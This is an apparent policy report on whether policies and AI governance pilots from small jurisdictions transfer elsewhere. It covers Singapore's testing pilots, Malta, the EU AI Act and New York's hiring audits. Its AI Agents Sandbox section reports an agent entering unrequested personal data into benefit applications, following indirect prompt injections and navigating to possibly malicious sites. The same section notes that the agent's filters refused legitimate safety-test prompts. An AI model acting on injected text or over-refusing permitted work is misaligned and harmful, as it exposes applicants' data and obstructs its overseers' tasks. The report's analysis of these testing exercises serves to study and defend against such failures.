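Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, looked for a similar pattern in a much larger set of copies, the legal systems that countries took from Europe, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Of the 49 countries in their sample, ten (including England, France, Germany and the United States) largely developed their own systems, and the other 39 received theirs from abroad.

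The researchers called a receiving country receptive if it adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified because it studied French and German law at length before drafting its civil code and left room for local custom. Colombia did not qualify, because it copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and made its few changes without considering their effect on business. Settler colonies such as Australia could qualify because their settlers already knew the English law they brought with them. By these criteria, 11 of the 39 countries were receptive.

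The outcome was an index of how well the law worked between 1980 and 1995, based on ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. Unreceptive countries scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than the others, after adjusting for the type of law they received and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The gap was 0.87 standard deviations with ratings from 1997 and 1998. Receptive countries did about as well as those that had developed their own law.

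Berkowitz and colleagues found few significant differences between the groups in how well their statutes protected shareholders and creditors. But the countries that had copied laws without adapting them were worse at enforcing their laws.

This is weaker evidence than a trial would provide. The researchers classified the countries themselves, and many of those they called unreceptive had been colonies, where colonial rule could have weakened the courts for other reasons. The control for OECD membership can't fully separate those reasons from unreceptiveness, because only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members. The main exporters of law were also large powers, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of size. It suggests that a government should adapt a foreign rule before adopting it. Berkowitz and colleagues recommend borrowing from countries with a similar legal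 heritage, or else investing heavily in information and training before the law takes effect.

### The policies nobody copied

People remember policies that spread better than those that did not. Hong Kong tested electronic road pricing from 1983 to 1985, long before London. The equipment worked, but the government dropped the plan after residents objected to the cost and to having their movements recorded. Voters rejected congestion charges by about three to one in Edinburgh in 2005 and by an even larger margin in Greater Manchester in 2008. Nobody knows whether charges would have worked as well in these places as in Stockholm.

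The cities that introduced congestion charges were probably not typical. London, Stockholm and New York all have extensive public transport, so drivers who didn't want to pay could get to work another way. In Cartwright's terms, public transport was an important support factor. A city without trains or frequent buses is less likely to introduce a charge and would probably benefit less from it.

People also tend to remember dramatic results. Oregon's reversal made news around the world, but historians seldom study a copied rule that had slightly less effect than the original. Any lesson from four famous cases is therefore a hypothesis that other cases might overturn. The cases also cannot show how often copying works, because nobody has a list of all the small-state policies that larger countries considered.

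### What separated the successes

Of the four policies, road pricing has the clearest record of having the same effect elsewhere, followed by inflation targeting. Both have outcomes that anyone can check. A city can count vehicles every day, and a statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month or quarter, so a government soon finds out if something is wrong. But an outcome is useful for judging a policy only if the policy affects it more than everything else does. Oregon also counted overdose deaths carefully, but fentanyl made the count almost useless for judging the law in its first years.

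Road pricing also needs few decisions from officials once it is running. Cameras record a minister's car much as they record anyone else's, whereas the loan officers in Bangladesh got tired and preferred easy cases. Portugal's commissions have to judge each person who comes before them, and New Zealand's ministers had to judge whether each department had done what it had agreed to do. These judgements are hard to copy because they depend on the people who make them.

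Inflation targeting is a partial exception, since McDermott and Williams stress that setting interest rates takes much judgement. But even a country of a billion people needs only one committee to do it. A policy that relies on a few skilled people at the centre should be easier to use in a large country than one that needs thousands in local offices.

The case for a local trial comes mainly from Stockholm, where a trial gave unusually good evidence of what the congestion charge did and let residents experience it before they voted on it. London and New York reduced traffic without a trial, so one is not essential for a charge to work. Oregon changed its drug law for the whole state at once. A six-month trial in two or three counties could not have settled the argument about fentanyl, but it would probably have shown that almost nobody called the hotline, and the state could then still have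 tried something closer to Portugal's commissions.

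## What AI governance pilots in small jurisdictions have shown

No AI governance pilot has yet produced outcome data comparable to Stockholm's traffic counts. Small jurisdictions have been running these pilots for only a few years, and the organisers have published far more about outputs, such as tests and guidance, than about outcomes, such as fewer people harmed by faulty software. Most organisers never set out to measure harm. What another country can learn from a pilot depends on who took part and what the organisers wanted to find out.

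### Singapore's testing toolkit

In May 2022 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released an early version of AI Verify, a testing toolkit, and invited companies everywhere to try it. More than 50 showed interest. A company using the toolkit runs software tests on its own model, answers a checklist about how it manages the model, and gets a report it can show to customers. The first version worked on models that sort or score data, such as one that rates loan applicants, but could not test chatbots. IMDA set no pass mark and warned that a system could go through the tests and still be biased or unsafe.

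Each company chose whether to take part and which model to test, so the 50 expressions of interest are evidence only of some demand. Anyone can download the software, though, so other governments can check Singapore's claims about it by running it on a local product.

Two governments may get different results from what looks like the same test. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build products on. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that minor differences in test design may change the results. A ministry that borrows a foreign test therefore needs the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules.

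### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

A language model that performs well on its own can fail inside a product. A hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, for instance, combines a model with patient records, clinical guidelines and older software, and a fault in any of them can produce a wrong answer. From February to May 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran a pilot to learn how to test whole products. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 organisations with generative AI products worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Hong Kong.

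All the companies in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot were volunteers. The foundation's notice, *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), invited expressions of interest by email. Products had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test them. These rules excluded demonstrations and companies testing their own products, but a company that feared what a tester might find could stay away. In 12 of the 17 products, the AI's output also went through a person before it was used.

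The pilot mainly found that the risks worth testing for depend heavily on a product's purpose. A company whose chatbot served public bodies in Malaysia worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, so its tester wrote attacks specific to Malaysia. A firm that screened job candidates tested for unfair bias by sex and race. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. A standard set of test questions would have missed most of these risks, and the testers rarely used one except to check for offensive or unsafe content.

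Even the choice of score depends on the use. A common measure of summaries gives equal weight to every important claim in the source, but a wrong number of polyps can make a summary of a colonoscopy report useless, however good the rest is. Changi General Hospital's tester therefore added two checks. It compared the facts the AI had extracted with a correct version that people had prepared, then ran the AI's facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see whether they led to the AI's recommendation. The checks could show whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline.

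Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, because the participants had spent much of their time deciding what to test. That is enough to catch common faults but not rare ones. If the cases resemble everyday use, the chance of missing a fault is

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − failure rate)^(number of cases)

A tester who runs 300 cases has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing a fault that affects one answer in 1,000. A chatbot with that fault that answers 10,000 questions a day would make the mistake about ten times daily.

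By the formula above, testers need about 92,000 random prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough, but that many would catch it only 63% of the time. Testers can do better by looking for likely failures instead of sampling at random, as Mohiuddin recommends. Two firms in the pilot ran tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases.

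The organisers did not ask for access to the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it also means a foreign government can't learn from the pilot's report how many products failed, how badly, or whether anybody fixed them. The report covers how people tested the products, which is what the organisers had said they wanted to learn.

Other countries can learn most from the difficulties. In 13 of the 17 cases, participants struggled to find or create suitable test data, even though they had volunteered and had specialist help. Less willing firms will probably find it at least as hard. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. At 75 hours each, testing 2,000 products would take about 90 people a year, and most of these tests would be too small to find rare faults. Practice and better software should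 reduce the work, but a government that plans to make such tests compulsory should first work out where the testers will come from.

Automation helps with testing, but human experts are still needed. Most testers used a second language model to judge the product's answers, since people can't read thousands of them, but people then had to check its judgments. In EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, the organisers say that human experts were essential at every stage. These experts have to know the subject, so a country with few doctors who can spare the time will struggle to test medical AI, however good its testing software is.

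IMDA used the pilot to help write the Starter Kit, a set of voluntary testing guidelines. At the consultation stage, the guidelines covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack (AI Verify Foundation, *What’s next?*). In July 2025 IMDA opened a longer-running successor to the pilot that would also test AI agents (Techgoondu, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections*, 2025). Another government could sensibly start from these guidelines and adapt the tests to local uses, but the pilot did not estimate how much harm the tests would prevent.

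### The AI Agents Sandbox

In August 2025, Google and three Singaporean agencies opened a sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out software, to test computer-use agents. These are AI systems that look at a screen and then click and type as a person would. The agencies were IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and GovTech, which builds the government's digital services. They ran the trials for about four months and published the results in May 2026.

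The partners picked three government tasks with different levels of risk, and Google supplied the technology. Teo had said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* that agencies under the digital ministry (MDDI) would get early access to Project Mariner, Google's agent. Google therefore had a commercial interest in the results, and the government had an interest in good relations with Google. MDDI's announcement, *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact*, presents the findings as part of a wider partnership between them.

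In the first task, the agent checked government websites for faults. It identified the ones testers had planted, including dead pages and filler text, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026). Planting faults is a good method because the testers know the right answer. But to decide whether the agent is worth using, a government would also want to know how many of those faults its existing software or staff would have found, and the agencies' summary doesn't compare them.

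The second task was to test the safety of chatbots before the government released them. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* reported that the agent typed prompts into them in several languages and formats with almost complete accuracy. Early on, however, the agent's own content filters blocked some of the prompts as harmful, even though the test depended on sending harmful prompts. A government that wants to use a commercial model for safety testing may therefore need the supplier to relax the model's filters. That might take much longer in a country that, unlike Singapore, doesn't have the supplier as a partner.

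In the third and riskiest task, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. It could guide them through the whole application and ask about gaps, such as incomplete financial information. The testers also gave it personal information that the form did not require. In a significant number of cases, the agent entered some of this information, and it only occasionally asked for confirmation first.

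The testers also looked for a security weakness called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as an advertisement on a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. The injected instructions could get the agent to treat a malicious action as necessary to finish its task. While working on the benefit applications, the agent also misread ordinary text as instructions and occasionally navigated away to other websites that might have been malicious.

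These findings are more convincing than the successes because Google had a strong reason to want its agent to look good, yet put its name to a report that described the failures. They are also easier to miss, because the agencies' short online summary calls the assistance trial a success and mentions privacy only as a general risk. Fintech News Singapore's account of the full report mentions the surplus personal data. An official in another country who read only the summary would get a more favorable impression of the trial.

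The agencies recommend matching human oversight to risk. A person should approve high-risk actions in advance, but could review low-risk ones afterwards if they can be reversed and things put right for anyone affected. The advice is sensible, but the trials did not compare different levels of oversight. An approval step that works with a few careful testers may become a formality when one clerk must approve 400 actions a day.

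Other governments have good reason to test any agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions before it handles real applications, since the weakness lies in the software and would be present wherever it was used. They have less reason to rely on the claim that agents could reduce the need for helplines and in-person help, because the "outcomes" the agencies list all describe what the agent could do. The list doesn't include staff hours saved or how many more eligible people received assistance.

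### A framework for agents

In January 2026, soon after the sandbox trials ended, Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and do, keep named people accountable for it, add technical safeguards, and tell users what they need to know to use it responsibly. Like Singapore's earlier frameworks, it is voluntary. The government revised it in May after more than 60 organisations commented.

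The comments make it more likely that the text is clear and that companies can follow it, so it is a useful first draft for ministries in other countries. But the consultation could not show whether the framework reduces failures. An organisation can call a safeguard practical without having used it, and the organisations that send comments tend to have lawyers and policy staff to write them.

### A Finnish prototype

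In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at Tampere University describe an online platform where companies and universities can try out AI together, and they are frank about what it can't show. The platform controls who may use which data and models, requires approval for sensitive requests, and keeps a log. The researchers interviewed senior technical staff at three companies for about an hour each, and reviewed the design every two weeks with DIMECC, the firm that coordinated the project.

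To test the controls, the researchers tried actions they had no permission to take, such as opening another organisation's projects, and the platform blocked them. They also found that audit logs and clear approvals seemed to matter more to the companies than advanced AI features. But the processors that users could request and receive on the platform were only simulated. The researchers conclude that such a simulation can test the logic of an approval process but not whether anyone could enforce it on real machines.

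Waseem and colleagues also warn that the prototype is not a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms test products with a regulator, sometimes with rules relaxed. A sandbox requires a competent authority, an agreed plan and somebody legally accountable, and the software provides none of these. They did no quantitative evaluation and urge caution about applying their results outside the Finnish network where they worked. Engineers elsewhere can reuse the published code and apply the project's lessons, such as building in access controls from the start. Governments cannot learn from the project how firms behave when a regulator is watching, because no regulator took part.

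### Malta's certificates

Malta, which has fewer than 600,000 people, offered to certify AI systems before most governments had any AI rules. In 2018, its Digital Innovation Authority introduced voluntary certificates for blockchain systems, which keep shared digital records. The extension to AI began in 2019 and was meant to become the world's first national AI certification programme, according to OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025). MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology* reports that a legal notice in 2020 widened the certificates beyond blockchain.

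The OECD now lists the programme as inactive and complete. Neither its entry nor the authority's account of the recognitions it issued in 2025 gives the number of AI systems certified. The programme may have ended because few companies applied, or because the European Union's AI Act was about to impose duties of its own. Without the numbers, nobody can tell whether companies wanted the certificates, let alone whether certified systems were safer. Camilleri Clarke's *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* quotes the authority's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, as saying that operators' feedback was "positive", but he was head of the scheme and was reporting what its customers had told him.

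Malta provides some evidence about administrative capacity. In 2022 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority had 21 employees. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2023) explains that qualified people were scarce in its field, and that the authority hired outside lawyers, technical experts and other professionals when it couldn't recruit its own. It spent about €454,000 on them, equal to roughly half its wage bill.

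By 2025 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority had 44 employees and was the lead regulator under Malta's version of the AI Act. According to its *Annual Report & Financial Statements*, it had replaced its blockchain certificates with a new assessment framework and was running a technology sandbox with ten active applications. Of these, two were continuing from earlier years, three finished, two joined, two were awaiting a decision and one had withdrawn. Several other EU governments asked Malta to explain how its sandbox worked. Officials can learn a lot about procedure from ten applications, such as how long a review takes, but ten are too few to show what the sandbox does for safety.

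### Eleven countries and territories

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) looked at places that mostly lack Singapore's advantages. *Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026) draws on workshops, meetings and visits in eleven countries and territories that took part in UNDP's programme on AI trust and safety. UNDP wanted to find out how governments were already making decisions about AI, and didn't try to rank them or design a rule for everyone.

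Its central finding is that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI when they buy software, sign contracts and install updates. These decisions have little to do with AI policy documents, and officials often make them without clear guidance or anyone to ask for approval. For example, a ministry might spend a year writing principles for chatbots while its payroll supplier adds a chatbot in a routine update. The ministry would not have applied its principles because nobody there had decided to adopt AI.

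People whom UNDP consulted in Trinidad and Tobago saw purchasing as a way to govern AI without waiting for a law. UNDP explains that officials can ask a supplier harder questions before signing and write clear expectations into the contract. They might demand test results or notice of any update that changes how the system behaves. Several institutions there share responsibility for overseeing AI, which makes coordination difficult. UNDP found a similar problem in Rwanda, which has about 14 million people and is slightly too large to count as a small jurisdiction. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026) reports that the country needed clearer arrangements for coordinating on AI risks and passing them up to someone who could act.

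Contract terms could work better or worse in a larger country. A global software company may refuse to rewrite its standard contract for Trinidad and Tobago, which has about 1.5 million people, even if it would do so for Brazil. But Brazil's thousands of local governments also buy software, and a good clause would not help them if their staff didn't read the supplier's reports.

UNDP argues that small states give early signals because governments with few staff run into AI's practical limits sooner and find problems harder to absorb. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing when the same problems appeared in small and large countries. The findings may well apply to more places than Singapore's do, since far more governments have too few trained officials than too many.

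UNDP's report describes some approaches as "working", but it relies on workshops and visits, which reveal what officials do and think and can't show whether faulty systems harmed fewer people. UNDP also ran the programme it drew on. A government elsewhere could search its own contracts and software updates for AI that nobody approved. This would cost little and quickly show whether it has the same problem. UNDP's findings can't be used to estimate how much a new contract clause would help.

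### Outputs without outcomes

The last column of this table gives a result that would show a benefit to the public.

| Project | Main outputs | Outcome that would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Testing toolkit; interest from over 50 companies | Fewer unfair or wrong decisions by tested models |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot | 17 products tested; lessons for testers | Fewer failures in use among tested products |
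| AI Agents Sandbox | Three trials; known weaknesses; advice on oversight | Fewer data leaks; more eligible people helped |
| Framework for agents | Guidance, revised after over 60 organisations commented | Fewer harmful actions by agents |
| Finnish prototype | Working software; lessons for engineers | Safer AI in participating companies |
| Malta's AI certification | Legal framework and guidance for applicants | Fewer failures in certified systems |
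| UNDP's report | Account of practice in eleven places | Fewer people harmed by AI in public services |

The published accounts of these projects include no figures for the last column and describe no comparison groups, so no project here measured whether it reduced harm.

### What the pilots were for

A sceptic could dismiss most of this evidence. The companies volunteered, so they were probably more careful than average. Similar selection made China's policy pilots look more successful than they were. The organisers also had something to gain. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation wanted their pilot to help create a market for AI testing, and the participating testing firms would be selling in that market. Malta was promoting itself as a base for technology companies.

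The lack of a comparison group is a particular problem with AI because the technology changes fast. Suppose a hospital's tool makes errors in 4% of its summaries before outside testing and in 2% a few months later. The testing may have helped, or the supplier may have switched to a better model. As with inflation targets, a before-and-after comparison can overstate the measure's effect. It can also understate the effect if people start to trust AI with harder work and incidents rise even though the rule is useful.

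The organisers can reasonably reply that they were trying to improve methods and find practical problems. The Assurance Pilot's stated aims were to contribute to testing standards, build the market and guide the development of testing software. Much of this doesn't require a comparison group. If text on a web page hijacks an agent once, the weakness exists, even though the testers were volunteers and Google paid for part of the work. The same is true of a missing set of test data or a content filter that blocks the tester. Wong's proposed incident-reporting pilot is also meant first to find practical difficulties, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not reducing incidents.

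Most of these projects could not have measured harm even if they had tried. Suppose that one AI product in ten causes a serious incident each year and that outside testing halves the risk. A trial would need about 430 tested products and 430 untested ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Assurance Pilot had 17. Serious incidents are probably rarer than one in ten, so the trial would need to be even larger. Small size is a handicap for a test site here, because a small country may not have 860 comparable products and several countries would have to pool their results.

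The reply is less convincing about methods. IMDA believes that its Starter Kit will help companies test better, and it could check this without waiting for someone to be harmed. It might plant 20 known faults in each of several products, as the Agents Sandbox did with websites, give the kit to a randomly chosen half of the testers, and count how many faults each group finds. Each product would then provide 20 results instead of one rare incident a year, so a few dozen testers might be enough. Another government could repeat the exercise with its own testers and languages before adopting the kit.

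The sceptic is also right that people later draw conclusions the pilots don't support. A minister might cite 17 tested products as proof that compulsory testing would protect patients, but the organisers did not investigate that claim or collect the results needed to assess it. The same pilot is good evidence of how many hours a ministry should budget, which experts it should hire first, and why a test written for an airport chatbot is inadequate for a hospital.

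## The same AI rules under strong and weak administrations

The pilots provide little evidence on how much administrative capacity matters, because each ran under one administration. Rules that many governments have to carry out provide better evidence. In the European Union, 27 national administrations must apply the same AI Act, much as the ministry and the charity in the Kenyan trial worked from the same contract. The administrations were not randomly assigned, and most of the Act's duties are too recent to have made products measurably safer. But the Act also set governments tasks with deadlines, and several organisations have recorded which governments completed them.

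### One Act, 27 administrations

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counts 88 responsibilities at the national level. One of the first was to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 2 August 2025. The market surveillance authority investigates AI products and can penalise their makers, while the notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify products.

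Most governments missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, keeps a country-by-country list, and on 17 June 2026 it showed nine states with both bodies in place. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two bodies, and six had appointed nobody. Population sorts the list like this:

| Population | Both bodies named | Partly settled | Nobody appointed |
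|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 million (15 states) | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Over 10 million (12 states) | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Size seems to matter. Eight small states had finished (Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia), but Italy was the only large one. If population made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The result depends somewhat on the population cutoff. Czechia, Greece, Portugal and Sweden have between ten and eleven million people and none had finished, so counting them as small lowers the share of small states that had finished from 53% to 42%. Small states also make up most of those that had appointed nobody, including Estonia, despite its reputation for digital government.

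Wealth explains less of the difference, since Austria and Belgium are among the EU's richer members and had appointed nobody, while Hungary and Lithuania are poorer than average and had finished their appointments.

The legal route probably explains part of the delay. Hungary named its authorities by government decree and Ireland by statutory instrument, which a minister can sign. Germany needed a law passed by both chambers of parliament, and it came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Small states may also have fewer bodies to consult, as their promoters say, though Ireland finished early even with the work shared among 15 existing regulators.

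Other counts give different totals because governments name authorities in stages. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight countries, three of them provisional. By 1 September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had identified 72 bodies across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and classed only Bulgaria and Iceland as undefined. That database seems to include some bodies that governments had chosen but not yet formally appointed.

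Even a formal appointment can leave gaps. Denmark counts as finished because a 2025 law named its authorities. But when the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, the responsible ministry still hadn't decided who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The rules require chatbots to tell users that they are AI and deepfakes to carry a label. The previous government had introduced a bill to settle who would supervise them, but it lapsed at the March election. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, complained that somebody who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to report it. Denmark ranks close to Singapore for government effectiveness, so this gap had more to do with the timing of the election than with the quality of the civil service.

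The few available staff numbers don't follow population. Malta's lead regulator had 44 employees in 2025, for fewer than 600,000 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the EU's own evaluation unit had 36, for 450 million people. This was just before the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models. The two bodies do different work, so the comparison doesn't show that Malta is better prepared.

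### Europe's missing sandboxes

The Act also required each member state to open an AI regulatory sandbox, alone or with others, by August 2026. A large country, Spain, came first. It set up a specialised AI agency in 2023, opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and that December published guidelines based on the experience. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain's sandbox was running, five countries were building theirs and 16 had announced no plans. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had already listed Denmark's as operational, probably because it counted a sandbox that Denmark had opened to test compliance with data protection law.

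The EU still had only one AI regulatory sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Germany's regulator had run only a simulation, which Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* lists as a pilot project. The EU then moved the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027. The European bodies that write technical standards for high-risk AI had also missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

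To run a sandbox, a regulator has to understand the product, agree a test plan with the company and decide what the results mean. Regulators often lack the technical or project management skills for this, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which summarises a discussion among officials and experts from seven countries. Luxembourg coordinates 11 authorities and innovation bodies in its sandbox. Israel has a fund that gives regulators money, legal advice and mentoring to start a sandbox. Marcelin expects some European authorities to get more resources than others, and warns that companies might then choose the least demanding sandbox.

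On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that the EU's national governments had agreed common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, including those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that, under the principles, governments should set clear rules on who can take part, who is liable and how a product leaves the sandbox for the market. They should also be able to stop an experiment that could cause harm. The principles encourage cross-border sandboxes and joint guidance on how to evaluate them.

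Comparable evaluations would let a Dutch official judge whether Spain's results are likely to hold in the Netherlands. But a recommendation is not binding and does not provide engineers. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, is more hopeful and sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Dutch government briefing, 1848's *Fiche* (2026), so there is no official estimate of what the principles will change.

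### New York's hiring audits

New York City shows what can happen after a government passes an AI rule, names an enforcer and starts enforcing it. The city has only about 8.5 million people, as many as a small country, but its annual budget of more than $100 billion is larger than most countries' budgets.

In July 2023, after two postponements, the city began to enforce Local Law 144, one of the first laws anywhere to require audits of AI. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates a ratio for each sex and racial group:

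impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software, though it may then face lawsuits under other laws.

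For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can tell from these counts how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, which means roughly that its score must count for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own software meets that test and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be breaking it.

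For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the audits. They concluded that the law's vague definitions left auditors, software vendors and employers to decide what it required in practice, and that job applicants were poorly protected as a result.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit that found the department had received two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. Even a perfect helpline might not have produced many complaints, because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved unless the employer sends the notice, and employers that ignore the law don't send it.

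The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. This is the most useful comparison in the episode because the law and the companies were the same and only the reviewers differed. State auditors have some reason to find fault, and some of the possible violations may not be real, but the gap is wide. The department acknowledged that it lacked the technical expertise to tell whether a company was using such software, and it hadn't asked the city's technology office for help.

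The law itself is partly to blame, because the department can't fine an employer whose software falls outside the definition, however many engineers it has. A city that copied the text would inherit this part of the problem even if its inspectors were good. The 17 possible violations reveal the other part, which would depend on the inspectors.

### From Singapore's framework to an ASEAN guide

Other governments have mostly taken voluntary guidance from Singapore, and the effects of such guidance are even harder to observe. In February 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), then ten countries with more than 650 million people, published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics while Singapore chaired its meetings of digital ministers.

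The guide draws heavily on Singapore's framework. Its guidance for organisations covers the same four areas in the same order: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with the people affected. It also keeps Singapore's method of using the likelihood and severity of harm to choose whether a person should make each decision, supervise the system or stay out of it. A supplement on generative AI followed in 2025, and its nine topics match those of Singapore's 2024 framework.

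Southeast Asian countries have followed ASEAN's guide to differing degrees. Brunei based its own guide on it and adopted its seven principles. Malaysia's 2024 guidelines also have seven principles, but not quite the same ones. Shared principles such as fairness and transparency are weak evidence of copying, since the OECD had published similar ones in 2019. Vietnam, which has about 100 million people, passed a binding law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, an approach closer to Europe's.

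Singapore clearly succeeded in getting its framework adopted, at least at the regional level. We can't tell whether the framework's effect transferred, because nobody has measured it, even in Singapore. Governments using the guide also don't have the agency that wrote the original, with its engineers and close relations with companies. In November 2026, after workshops with Southeast Asian governments, the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* reported that their difficulty was no longer defining principles but "making them work in practice". Officials wanted to know what to do first and how to coordinate ministries.

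### Similar subjects, different powers

The same pattern appears well beyond Southeast Asia. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It covers places that regulate general-purpose AI without hosting a frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

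Schwab and colleagues found that the twenty jurisdictions differed much more in their powers than in the subjects they covered. Sixteen dealt with at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision on every subject, but only five had more than one on each. Almost every body set up to evaluate models lacked the power to act on what it found, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

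Suppose two countries each announce an AI incident-reporting system. In one, a hospital must report a serious failure within days, and an inspector can order it to stop using the software. In the other, a hospital can choose whether to fill in a web form. A table of national policies would list both countries as having incident reporting.

The mapping covers the text of policy documents and not what officials do. Voluntary guidance can work if companies value the regulator's goodwill, and New York's law was binding. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the policies of eight jurisdictions, including Singapore, and states that its scores describe policy on paper and do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. The 22% therefore measures legal force and not administrative capacity.

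### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for a government adopting the form of a successful institution without its ability to act. The idea comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes have evolved the coloured bands of venomous ones, so predators leave them alone. A government can benefit in a similar way, because donors, investors and other governments can easily check whether it has an anti-corruption agency but would need months to find out whether the agency catches anybody. Uganda once scored 99 out of 100 for its anti-corruption laws in an international assessment, but far lower for its practice.

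Mimicry can happen in good faith, as when an official with six months to write an AI policy copies a respected one and then finds that there is no money for inspectors. The copy can still do harm because it removes the pressure to do more. Once a country has an AI authority, the problem looks solved to anyone who doesn't check what the authority has done.

The label would be unfair to some of the weak bodies in the mapping. Some governments built the capacity to observe AI before deciding what to require, and an institution that starts out only on paper can acquire staff later, as Malta's regulator did. New York's law doesn't quite fit the label either, since the city had no successful law to copy. A mimic and a merely young agency may look the same in their first year, but their later records of inspections, orders and penalties would help to tell them apart.

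### Eighty-nine thousand people and no AI regulator

The Cayman Islands, a self-governing British territory, decided against the standard form. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the islands' digital strategy, describes the choice in *When the framework doesn't fit*. The islands have 89,000 people, a small civil service and no specialist AI regulator. Yet residents use the same platforms and automated decision systems as people in London, and the islands' financial firms handle transactions of global importance.

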